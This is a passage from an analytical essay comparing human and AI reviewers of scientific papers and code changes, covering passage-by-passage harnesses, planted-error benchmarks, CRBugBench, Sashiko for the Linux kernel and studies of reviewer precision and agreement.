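The checklists made no significant difference beyond the request itself, though groups of about 40 are too small to rule out a modest benefit. In one earlier study that Braz and colleagues summarise, undergraduates with a checklist found more flaws and raised half as many false alarms, but several other studies found no difference. Some developers said the checklist made them reread lines they had passed over, but it couldn't supply missing knowledge. One developer with a checklist considered the use of MD5, an insecure hash function, and decided it was a good choice.

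### What more time would cure

More hours would help human reviewers with volume, but a lack of breadth probably doesn't explain all of these failures. A team with enough people could keep each review short and give the last file to someone who hasn't read the others, much as a harness can give a model each passage separately. Asking the same person to take longer may not be enough, because total review time did not predict who found either bug in the file-order experiment.

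Time seems to help most with oversights. In the experiment with the MD5 flaw, developers who spent longer were more likely to find the exposed data, but not significantly more likely to find MD5. Among those asked to look for security problems, most who missed the exposed data said they had overlooked it, whereas most who missed MD5 said they lacked the knowledge. The comparison isn't conclusive, since people who take longer may also be more careful.

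A second look does little for someone who doesn't know what to look for. After the review with the SQL injection and the negative number, Braz and colleagues told the developers that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again. Of the 80 who had missed it, 60 still didn't find it, although some may have skipped the second look because they thought they had already found it. The flaw was probably a blind spot for many of these developers, which makes it a problem of depth.

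Slowing people down hasn't solved the problem either. Becker and colleagues report that people still missed rare targets more often when earlier researchers made them wait before answering. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes four experiments in which people saw where they had looked, and the feedback appeared to help in only one. Planting known targets works better, and airports already add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags to train and monitor screeners. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets also produced more false alarms in an earlier set of experiments. The benefit also depends on the planted targets resembling the real ones, so planting sign errors in drug trial reports would probably not help a statistician notice a false assumption about dropouts.

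People checking GPT-4's answers became more confident in the wrong ones during the time they were given to check. Another 20 minutes of checking might have made them more confident still. Hiding the model's answer until they had finished their own research might work better, but Recchia and colleagues did not test this.

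## Reviewing scientific papers passage by passage

A program can give the last page of a paper as much attention as the first by handing each passage to a model as a separate task. OpenAIReview, an open-source paper reviewer from the Chicago Human+AI Lab, does this. Nguyen and colleagues used it as the harness for their passage-by-passage results.

OpenAIReview converts the paper to text and splits it at paragraph breaks into passages of up to about 8,000 characters, or somewhat more than a thousand words. It then goes through them in order, giving the model each passage along with the five before it, the two after it and a running summary of the paper so far. The prompt lists eight kinds of problem, including wrong signs and indices, symbols that contradict an earlier definition, numbers that disagree with a table elsewhere, skipped steps in a derivation, overstated claims and methods too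 vague to reproduce. To limit false alarms, it also includes instructions to ignore formatting and drop any concern that the surrounding text resolves.

After each passage, a separate call to the model updates the summary with new notation, equations, theorems, assumptions and claims. The summary is capped at a tenth of the paper's length or 4,000 tokens, whichever is greater. With it, the model can detect that a late proof uses a symbol in a way that contradicts its definition many pages earlier. But the update prompt excludes experimental results, so the summary may omit a count of 412 patients on page 9, and the model could then miss that page 66 gives the count as 421. After the last passage, a final call merges comments about the same problem. With two of the smaller models, merging cut the average list from about 13 comments to 9 or 10.

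Reviewing a paper passage by passage takes much more computation than reviewing it with a single prompt. Nguyen and colleagues ran two leading models both ways on the first ten pages of 74 machine learning papers. The passage-by-passage reviews cost $177 in total, or roughly $1.20 each, and the single-prompt reviews cost $27, or roughly $0.18 each.

### Planting thousands of errors

To measure recall, Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in a different set of 74 papers in eight fields, from computational complexity to genomics. A script searched each paper's source file for equations, theorems, proofs and paragraphs about claims or experiments. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, chose some of these passages and wrote a false version of each, with an explanation of the mistake. A program discarded edits that changed nothing or garbled the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, then discarded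 edits that looked like typing errors or weren't demonstrably wrong. That left 3,365 errors, a median of 46 per paper.

One of the researchers checked a sample of 40 planted errors and judged 33 to be real errors, 5 to be ambiguous and 2 not to be errors. If the whole benchmark is similar, about one planted error in six is doubtful, and a good evaluator would be right to pass over some of these. An evaluator got credit only if a comment quoted the altered text and explained what was wrong with it. Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the errors, also judged the explanations.

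Running the leading models on every paper would have cost too much, so the main comparison uses 24 papers, three from each field:

| Model | Recall in one go | Recall passage by passage | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% | 11.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% | 24.8 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.4% | 52.6% | 21.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 45.4% | 14.0 |
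| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 33.0% | 18.3 |

Every model did better when it reviewed papers passage by passage. With only 24 papers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's passage-by-passage result did not differ significantly from those of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reading each paper in one go. But the stronger models weren't at their best, because the researchers ran all six models without reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

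Nguyen and colleagues conclude that model strength matters more for recall than harness design, since GPT-5.5 reached 59.8% with a single prompt and the harness added only about 12 points. That conclusion fits GPT-5.5, but the harness added 25 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, nearly as much as the 29-point gap between the two models with a single prompt.

Together, the six models caught 83.3% of the errors, 11.7 points more than GPT-5.5 alone. The models miss partly different errors, so combining their findings can catch errors that a single model would miss on every pass. It would also combine their false alarms, which the benchmark doesn't count.

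Dividing the paper up isn't enough by itself. Another open-source system, coarse, also sends sections to separate agents, but an editorial step then filters their comments. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash it caught 20.7% of the errors, fewer than the same model caught with one simple prompt. Reviewer3, a commercial product, caught 26.5%. Both systems report only the five to ten comments they rank highest, and Nguyen and colleagues think this explains most of the shortfall.

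Longer lists of comments probably also explain part of OpenAIReview's advantage. On the weaker machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 wrote an average of 7 comments in one go and 22 passage by passage, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 5 and 14. A model given a single prompt seems to stop early, even when the prompt asks for every problem. This matters a lot on a paper with dozens of planted errors, but it would matter less on a real paper with two or three serious flaws, as long as the model mentioned those first.

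### Small slips gained least

If breadth helps most with local flaws, reading passage by passage should have helped most with small mathematical slips. For GPT-5.5 it did the opposite:

| Type of planted error | In one go | Passage by passage |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental design and analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claims | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning in proofs | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Small mathematical slips | 45.8% | 47.3% |

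Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the running summary can't help with an error that is already visible within one equation. That explains why the summary didn't help, but the closer look at each equation still should have. GPT-5.5 missed more than half of the slips either way, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

The benchmark doesn't distinguish between several possible explanations for the missed slips. Checking a sign may take a few lines of algebra, and a model that answers without working them out will miss the wrong sign however short the passage is. In that case the slips are close to being blind spots, and the remedy is more depth. The prompt's instruction to skip anything a reader in the field would immediately resolve may also discourage reports of small slips. And some slips are less local than they look. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was supposed to keep a slip only if the altered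 symbol or number conflicted with its use elsewhere in the paper, so the evidence against it could be in another passage.

Passage-by-passage review did raise the four cheapest models' recall of small slips, by about 10 points across all 74 papers. Their recall of false claims rose more, from 29.6% to 48.6%. The real gain on slips may be larger, because the published counts by type of error leave out some misses that are in the overall counts. They omit 1,890 from the single-prompt reviews but only 970 from the passage-by-passage reviews, which makes the single-prompt reviews look better than they were.

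GPT-5.5 did worse with the harness in one field, mathematics. On the three papers in that field, it caught 79.3% of the errors when reviewing each paper in one go and 62.1% when reviewing passage by passage. A long proof may be easier to follow whole than in pieces, but three papers are too few to establish that, and the smaller models did better on mathematics when they went passage by passage.

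### Dividing a review by criterion

A harness can also give the model the whole paper several times and ask a different question each time. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, did this for every paper that reached full review. GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, covering its story (the problem and whether the evidence supports the main argument), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day for under $1 each. The AI reviews were labelled as such, gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers.

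To test the system, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors, also written by an AI model, in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. A single prompt caught 42.9% of them and the full system caught 63.9%. Recall of errors in a paper's story rose from 35.3% to 67.3%, while recall of errors in correctness, which includes equations and proofs, rose from 61.1% to 76.4%. Here too, dividing up the work improved recall less for technical errors than for errors in the story, although the single prompt had already done best on the technical ones.

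The system also dropped some of the errors it found. The significance stage caught 53.3% of significance errors, but only 44.8% appeared in the final review.

Authors and programme committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires about individual human and AI reviews. On a five-point scale, they rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.48 points higher for thoroughness. They also rated the AI reviews as more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors (by 0.22 points). Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

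These are opinions from people who chose to answer and who knew which reviews came from an AI. Authors were more enthusiastic than the committee, and nobody checked whether the technical errors they credited the AI with finding were real.

### Forty-five scientists judge the criticisms

Neither benchmark of planted errors measured precision. Users of OpenAIReview's public website can vote on the comments they receive, which gives a hint about precision. Of 27,587 comments, 407 got a vote in favour and 283 a vote against. An AI model classed 109 of the 283 as false alarms, 49 as trivial and 63 as correct points that the user had rejected. Only 2.5% of comments got a vote, so the votes don't give a usable estimate of precision.

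*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is a much better source. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models, which could open the supplementary files and code as well as the paper. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

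| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, highly significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 made more mistakes than the best human, but a larger share of its criticisms met all three standards. On this combined measure, the other two models were statistically indistinguishable from the best human, and all three models clearly outperformed the worst human.

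The prompt limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms each, while the human reviews contained an average of 8.8 and in one case 72. Kim and colleagues describe the limit as a stricter bar for the AI, but it could equally help the AI's average score, because a reviewer limited to five criticisms will leave out the weakest ones. In total, the best human reviewers' criticisms received 544 ratings that met all three standards, while GPT-5.2's received 259.

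However, the limit does not seem to have made the AI look better than it was. Kim and colleagues later built an automated version of the study, in which an AI model judges the criticisms in place of the scientists. When they raised the limit from five criticisms to fifteen, GPT-5.4's reviews grew from an average of 3.6 criticisms to 7.4, and the share that met all three standards stayed at about 95%. Its recall of the criticisms that scientists had rated best in the human reviews rose from 26.6% to 42.3%. The same automated judge gave OpenAIReview, running on Claude Opus 4.7, a score of 57.6% for an average of about 19 comments. That score is lower than the share of its comments that were correct, because a correct but minor comment counts against it.

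The main result therefore shows that the few things the AI reviewers chose to report were good, not that they found more. The scientists' written remarks suggest that breadth contributed a lot to this, although it looks like depth at first. Of 132 remarks about strengths, 45 praised checks of statistics and methods, 28 praised inspection of the code, and 15 praised the detection of mismatches between sections. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared an equation with the submitted program, and said that doing this regularly would take too long. The scientist could presumably have found the same discrepancy by opening the code. Another 27 remarks praised specialised technical knowledge, which is closer to depth.

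The weaknesses also varied. The most common, with 54 of 260 remarks, was ignorance of what a field considers normal. GPT-5.2 complained that a particle physics paper didn't give enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis. The scientist replied that CERN keeps such details internally and that authors aren't expected to release them. The paper did lack those details, but this had no bearing on its quality, and rereading it would not have corrected the mistake. Another 46 remarks were about demands that were too harsh or outside the scope of the paper.

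Another 37 remarks described an AI reviewer reporting something as missing when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5 reported that an air-quality paper had not corrected a known bias in its climate models, although the paper described the correction in several lines, including an equation. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the way the system summarises text that is too long for the model to hold at once, which loses details. An evaluator can therefore open every file and still not have access to a passage when it needs it.

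### When reviewers agree

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two reviewers made the same point. They paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another, and had GPT-5.4 decide whether both found the same fault with the same part of the paper. About 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two humans. Three AI reviewers therefore provide much less than three times as much information as one, just as the panel of nine AI judges provided only about as much as two independent votes.

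Part of the difference comes from the length of the reviews. If two reviewers list four criticisms each and agree on two, 2 of the 16 pairs match, or 12.5%. If they list eight each and agree on four, only 4 of the 64 pairs match, or about 6%, although they agree on half their points in both cases. The AI reviews were about half as long as the human ones, so this effect could roughly double the figure for AI reviewers, but it can't account for a sixfold difference.

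Agreement between humans and AI was much lower. An AI reviewer repeated 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and a second human repeated 26%. Three AI reviewers together commented on the parts of the paper that drew 83% of the human criticisms, but they made the same point in only 46% of cases.

About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing the human reviewers had written. The scientists judged 82% of these to be correct, almost the same share as for the AI criticisms that humans had also made. The unmatched criticisms were somewhat less likely to be highly significant, at 58% compared with 64%. An AI reviewer added to a human panel therefore finds real flaws that the panel missed.

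### Attention to the appendix

The wrong sign in the drug trial report was in an appendix because human reviewers are least likely to look there. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) asked four recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to review 800 conference papers with at least 15 pages of appendix, and traced each criticism to the section it came from. On papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, 62% of the AI criticisms drew on the appendix. In human reviews from before AI assistance was common, the figure was 8.4%.

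Human criticisms quickly became less frequent as the appendix went on, while AI criticisms continued past page 30. The AI reviewers almost never criticised the opening pages, where a paper explains its problem and why it matters. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a reviewer can read everything without weighing it all.

Newer models draw more of their criticisms from appendices. The share was less than 30% for GPT-5, compared with 60% to 70% for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The same shift seems to be happening in reviews that humans submit. In ICLR reviews, the share of appendix-related criticisms rose from 6.1% in 2024 to 11.3% in 2025 and 27.6% in 2026. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that reviewers are passing on what their AI tools found, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

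"Bias" may be too strong a word for some of the models' use of the appendix. Only 14% of the AI criticisms rested on the appendix alone. The rest of the 62% that drew on the appendix also drew on the main text, for example by pointing out that an equation used one weight and the appendix reported another. If a paper has nine pages of main text and fifteen of appendix, a reviewer who picked pages at random would take more than 60% of single-page criticisms from the appendix. By that standard the models still favour the main text. They differ from human reviewers mainly in checking one part against the other, which would catch many mismatches that a single passage doesn't reveal.

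Whether this makes for a better review depends on how many of the criticisms are right, which Ghosh and colleagues didn't measure. Many of the criticisms were requests for more repetitions, significance tests or confidence intervals. Authors can nearly always provide more of these, so a request like this may be reasonable without identifying a flaw.

### Which flaws each kind of reviewer finds

Human reviewers comment on only a small part of what they could discuss in a paper. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) sorted the reviews of 3,900 machine learning papers into 23 subcategories, such as the originality of the method or the quality of the experiments. The average reviewer touched on 5.1 of them, and all the reviewers of a paper together touched on 9.2. Reviewers may have left out some subcategories because there were no problems to report, but they usually note strengths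 too, so the omissions are probably due in part to limited breadth.

AI reviewers can report a larger share of a paper's known flaws than human reviewers do, but many don't. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) pooled the flaws that any human or AI review had raised for each of 600 papers, then used an AI model to discard those that the reviewed paper didn't support. Human reviews contained an average of 31.1% of the critical flaws in the pool. An AI system called Reviewer2, which breaks a review down by aspect, found 64.4%. Another system found 34.9%, and the remaining three found between 19.7% and 24.5%, less than the human reviews.

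This method favours reviewers who write long lists, since every valid flaw that only they mention enters the pool and counts as a miss for everyone else. A flaw that all the reviewers missed isn't counted. Reviewer2 did not get its recall by guessing, since only 3.6% of the flaws it raised were invalid, compared with 16.2% for the worst system. Phan and colleagues warn that both figures are too low because their checking model rarely rejected anything. Finding most of the critical flaws didn't require a splitting harness. On a subset of 60 papers, the inexpensive DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found 68.5% of them with a single prompt.

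Phan and colleagues also report a "depth" score, which measures how much of a review consists of supporting evidence and how specific that evidence is. Reviewer2 scores 0.363, below the human score of 0.493. A reviewer could score well without recognising any subtle flaws.

Together, the studies suggest that AI reviewers are best at finding flaws that a reader can establish from the submission itself, such as a claim that goes further than the results, a missing statistical check, a program that doesn't do what the paper describes, or an appendix that contradicts the main text. Not all of these flaws are shallow, but a human specialist would recognise many of them immediately after spending the hours needed to reach them.

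Human reviewers do better than AI systems when a judgment depends on knowing the field. They can tell whether an idea is new, whether the question was worth asking and whether an apparent gap is standard practice. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of reviews of 70 machine learning papers, humans raised about nine concerns per paper that none of the AI systems did, mostly about novelty, scope and motivation. The most frequent complaint in the written feedback on the AI reviews at AAAI-26 was that they judged novelty and significance poorly, even though the system had web search and instructions to compare related work.

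Small mathematical slips are hard to place on either side, because GPT-5.5 missed about half of them even when it went through the paper passage by passage, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't ask any humans to look for the same ones. A flaw like the dropout assumption is even harder to place, because none of these studies tested both kinds of reviewer on that kind of flaw.

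## Reviewing code changes

Software projects usually keep better records of their flaws than scientific journals do. When a bug gets past a reviewer, the program may later fail, and someone reports the failure and fixes the code. Most projects also store every change, so researchers can find the one that introduced the bug and give it to an AI reviewer. These bugs are authors' real mistakes that human reviewers missed, unlike the planted errors in most tests of paper review.

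A code review usually covers one pull request, and the reviewer helps decide whether to merge it into the project's main code. This is a smaller job than scanning a whole codebase for security flaws.

### What an AI code reviewer receives and returns

The simplest AI reviewer receives only a diff, which lists the lines a change adds and removes. Most current reviewers are agents, models that repeatedly choose an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and use the result to choose the next. An agent also receives the pull request's title and description, a copy of the repository (the project's code and history) and tools for searching, reading and running the code. It can therefore follow a function call from the changed lines to a file the change didn't modify.

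In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) recorded what ten models did with this access. The agents usually began with the diff and the project's history. They spent 75% of their steps reading and searching and only 8% running code, although running code can settle questions that reading can't. On one task, for example, Claude Opus 5 installed the development tools and built a small test, which proved that the published program lacked a library file. Some agents also worked for much longer than others. Half of GPT-5.6 Sol's reviews had ended by step 17, and half of Claude Opus 5's by step 35.

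The agent returns a list of findings, ranked by severity. A finding typically names the file and lines and explains what will go wrong.

### Tracing bugs to the changes that introduced them

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published CRBugBench, a benchmark that measures how many real bugs such agents catch. Its public part has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. Each task is a past pull request with one known bug.

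In half of the tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the code was merged. The researchers found these bugs by searching old review discussions for problems that a reviewer had raised and the code's author had addressed. They used an AI model to discard comments that weren't about bugs, such as those on style or naming. The agent reviews the version of the code that the human commented on.

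In the other half, people found the bug only after merging. The researchers started from a later pull request that fixed a reported bug and worked backwards. The bug was probably in the lines that the fix removed or changed, and the project's history shows which earlier pull request last touched each of those lines. The one that accounts for the most lines is the likely source. This method, called SZZ, can identify the wrong change if someone tidied the faulty line after the bug was introduced. Claude Opus 4.8 therefore checked whether each change had introduced the bug, which cut the candidates from 1,168 to 736.

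The researchers examined 40 of the resulting bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable by a reviewer. The agents worked on a copy of the repository with all later history deleted, and nobody told them that there was a bug. Three AI models decided by majority vote whether a finding described the known bug.

The main measure is recall within the first five findings, since a developer may not read a longer list. These are the results for seven of the ten models:

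| Model | Bugs humans caught before merging | Bugs found after merging | Average | Findings per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.7% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 2.8 | $1.39 |
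| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 2.3 | $1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 33.0% | 2.9 | $0.24 |

The best result rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5 in July. Much of this gain came with longer lists, as Claude Opus 5 reports nearly three times as many findings. If only the top-ranked finding counted, the result would have risen from about 36% to 42%. The benchmark doesn't measure how many of the extra findings are false alarms.

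Every model did worse on the bugs that human reviewers had missed. This suggests that bugs hard for people to find also tend to be hard for AI, which limits how many bugs each can catch that the other misses. But the two halves of the benchmark come from different kinds of record, so they may differ in other ways.

### Why the human score is 50%

Yang and colleagues report that humans alone caught 50% of the bugs, the best agent 71.9%, and the two together 82.1%. The human figure is 50% because they built half the benchmark from bugs that human reviewers had caught and half from bugs that reviewers had missed. If the benchmark had 800 caught bugs and 200 missed ones, humans would score 80%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 76.5%.

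The researchers report finding similar numbers of both kinds of bug, but this doesn't by itself justify the even split. The numbers depend on which discussions and bug reports passed their filters, and they leave out bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

The combined figure has the same origin. People caught half the bugs and Claude Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1% to make 82.1%. The separate figures are more informative because they show that the agent caught nearly two thirds of the bugs that had got past human review but missed about a fifth of those that people had caught. The combined figure also assumes that people would review just as carefully when they can see an agent's comments, but an experiment the researchers cite found that AI reviews redirect people's attention.

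### Which bugs the agents missed

Yang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each feature of a bug or a change relates to the odds of detection, holding the other features constant. The odds are the chance that the agent catches the bug divided by the chance that it misses it. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds double, which would raise a 50% chance of detection to 67%.

| Feature | Odds ratio | What a 50% chance becomes |
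|---|---|---|
| The bug is visible in the diff itself | 2.62 | 72% |
| The bug is severe | 1.91 | 66% |
| The change mixes more kinds of modification | 0.80 | 44% |
| The change is larger (by one standard deviation) | 0.59 | 37% |
| The change fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | 0.52 | 34% |
| The bug affects usability, not basic function | 0.45 | 31% |

Whether a flaw is visible in the diff roughly matches whether it is local or non-local. The agents could open any file in the repository, but they did much better when the evidence was in the changed lines.

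Review agents usually opened the right file but often missed the bug. Across six leading models, 95.6% of reviews opened the file with the bug, 80.2% reported something about that file, and 56.2% identified the bug. Reviews that opened the file therefore identified the bug about 59% of the time. At that rate, opening the right file every time would raise recall by less than three percentage points. But an agent that opens the file may still not see the information that exposes the bug, because it may read only part of the file, or the information may be in another file or in the documentation of an outside library.

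Some agents also trusted the code's author too much. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the code was supposed to do. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

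The benchmark also has 800 tasks from two private repositories at one large company, where recall fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, but adjusting for this explains just a fifth of the gap. Much of the rest may arise because finding the bugs requires knowledge that only the company's developers have. The models may also have learned from the public projects during training, perhaps including some of the later bug fixes, which they can't have done with the private code. If they did, the 71.9% is too high for new software.

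The regression also suggests that human reviewers are relatively better than agents at catching maintainability problems (odds ratio 2.70) and relatively worse at catching severe bugs (0.45). Part of this may come from how the researchers collected the bugs. Those found after merging come from reports of faulty behaviour, and code that is merely hard to maintain seldom prompts such a report. The benchmark would therefore rarely include the maintainability problems that reviewers miss, though it probably would include the severe bugs they miss.

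### Thorough prompts, extra agents and longer reasoning

The default prompt tells the agent to report only important findings. When Yang and colleagues asked for a comprehensive list instead, Claude Opus 4.8's recall rose by 5.8 percentage points and its cost by 10%. Claude Opus 5, which already wrote long lists, gained nothing. The researchers also tried several ways of adding agents to GPT-5.6 Sol:

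| GPT-5.6 Sol | Bugs humans caught before merging | Bugs found after merging | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| Thorough prompt | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.59 |
| Second agent improves the review | 67.1% | 52.0% | $3.62 |
| Three reviews, merged | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.31 |
| Reviews from three different models, merged | 66.8% | 52.8% | $6.24 |
| Five reviews, merged | 70.4% | 53.6% | $9.77 |
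| Agent delegates parts of the review | 61.9% | 55.0% | $6.44 |

One thorough review caught slightly more bugs than five ordinary reviews merged together, for about a sixth of the cost. However, this comparison probably understates what the five reviews found, because the agent that merged them listed only about four findings, one more than a single review contains, and likely dropped some real bugs. Dropped bugs may also explain why reviews from three different models did no better than three from the same model, even though different models should be less likely to miss the same bugs.

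Longer reasoning produced the largest gain. GPT-5.6 Luna's recall rose from about 36% at the lowest reasoning setting to 57% at the highest, for 23 times the cost. Recall was already 55.9% in the main comparison, which used a setting below the highest, so raising it further added little. More reasoning can increase both breadth and depth, since the agent can open more files and think longer about each one.

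### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, send proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists. Gushchin's *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (March 2026) announced an AI reviewer that reads every patch on the main list and several others. The reviewer used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model, and Google, Gushchin's employer, provided the computing power.

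Sashiko divides a review by criterion, much as the AAAI-26 system did for papers. According to the Linux Foundation's documentation, *Sashiko*, seven stages each examine a different aspect of a patch: its purpose, whether the code does what the description claims, logic errors, memory handling, conflicts between tasks that run at the same time, security and hardware. Four more stages merge duplicates, check the remaining concerns against the code, estimate their severity and write an email to the developer.

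Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs whose fixes carried a "Fixes:" tag, a line that identifies the change that introduced the bug. Sashiko found about 53% of them, up from the low 30s a couple of months before. Some of the bugs it missed, such as performance problems and certain build failures, may be impossible to see by reading the code.

The announcement adds that "100% of these issues were missed by human reviewers", and the Linux Foundation calls Sashiko "in some sense" already "above the human level". The 100% is true, but only because the test includes only bugs that got past human reviewers. Suppose reviewers stop 900 of every 1,000 bugs. Their recall is 90% overall, but zero on the 100 bugs that reach the kernel. If they stopped only 100 of every 1,000, their recall on the bugs that reached the kernel would still be zero. Sashiko would likewise score zero on a test made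 up of bugs that people caught and it missed.

The result suggests that a second reviewer of this kind could stop about half of the bugs that now get through, if developers notice and act on its reports. It doesn't show that Sashiko has more depth than kernel developers, who may have missed many of these bugs for lack of time. It also doesn't show how many bugs Sashiko would find among those that people already catch.

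Estimates of Sashiko's precision vary. The Linux Foundation puts false alarms "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks. Exelbierd's *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) describes a dispute between two kernel developers. Andrew Morton, who wanted to make Sashiko reviews mandatory for memory management code, cited a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes replied that this was the rate per review, not per comment. If ten reviews contain three comments each, and six of the reviews identify one real bug each, the hit rate per review is 60% but the precision is only 20% (6 of 30 comments).

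Sashiko can also send correct reports to the wrong person. It reads the code around a patch and may report an old bug that the patch's author didn't create. Most reviews contain no such comments, but those that do often have several, according to LWN's summary of the same post (*Exelbierd*, 2026). Someone still has to fix these bugs, but a newcomer who sent in a small patch may not be the best person to do it.

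Kernel developers have since increased their use of AI review. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that by October 2026 they had secured a budget for using Meta's models and were running several leading models on each patch to filter out problems that a model had invented.

### Human comments that ChatGPT did not repeat

Human reviewers comment on more than bugs. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, February 2026) examined 447 human comments on 179 pull requests and asked ChatGPT-4 Turbo to review the same files. The model made only 45 of the same comments (10%), or 23% counting partial matches, such as finding the same problem but suggesting a different remedy.

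This is much lower than the 79.6% of human-caught bugs that Claude Opus 5 found. ChatGPT-4 Turbo is a much older model, and it saw one file at a time with no tools. The two studies also counted different things. About 60% of the human comments in the ChatGPT study suggested refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), and CRBugBench leaves such comments out. But that difference doesn't explain the low figure, because ChatGPT did about equally badly on bugs. Some disagreement is also normal between human reviewers, who repeated only 26% of each other's criticisms in the study of *Nature* papers.

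ChatGPT's reviews got worse when it was shown more code. When Crupi and colleagues supplied all the changed files and the files those import, the share of human comments that ChatGPT repeated fell to 4%. It also approved 56% of the pull requests without complaint, up from 4%. More specific questions didn't help either. The researchers asked directly about three kinds of problem that ChatGPT had always missed, for example whether the function names were appropriate. ChatGPT replied "ok" every time, so it probably couldn't detect these problems.

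ChatGPT also made 1,189 comments that matched nothing the humans had written. The researchers inspected 292 of them and could judge 269. They considered 115 meaningful, about 40% of those inspected. Another 68 were wrong or irrelevant, and 86 were too general to be very useful. One of the meaningful comments identified a bug that the human reviewers had missed in Certbot, a program that manages security certificates for websites. The code was supposed to shorten a list of failed domains, but it stored the result in the list of renewed ones. A person who noticed this could easily have recognised it as a mistake.

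Crupi and colleagues expect such an AI reviewer to increase the time people spend on review, because people still have to inspect the code themselves and then check the AI's comments.

### A smaller model against a larger one

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), a study from June 2026, seems to show that a weaker model can be a better reviewer. It compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 short changes with planted bugs and 50 real pull requests:

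| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 29.3% | 24.8% |
| Precision | 48.6% | 55.8% |
| F1 | 0.365 | 0.343 |
| F1 weighted by severity | 0.485 | 0.543 |
| Cost per review | $0.003 | $0.010 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, which is high only if both are high. The smaller model had the higher F1, but it did worse when severe bugs counted for more.

The smaller model's advantage in recall seems to come from reporting more. On a separate benchmark of 50 pull requests with 136 known problems, it made 172 reports and found 56 of the problems, while the larger model made 85 reports and found 30. Both its reports and the problems it found were about double the larger model's. The smaller model may report problems on less evidence. Kumar and colleagues gave both models the same prompt and didn't test whether asking the larger one for a longer list would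 let it catch up, as some models did in CRBugBench.

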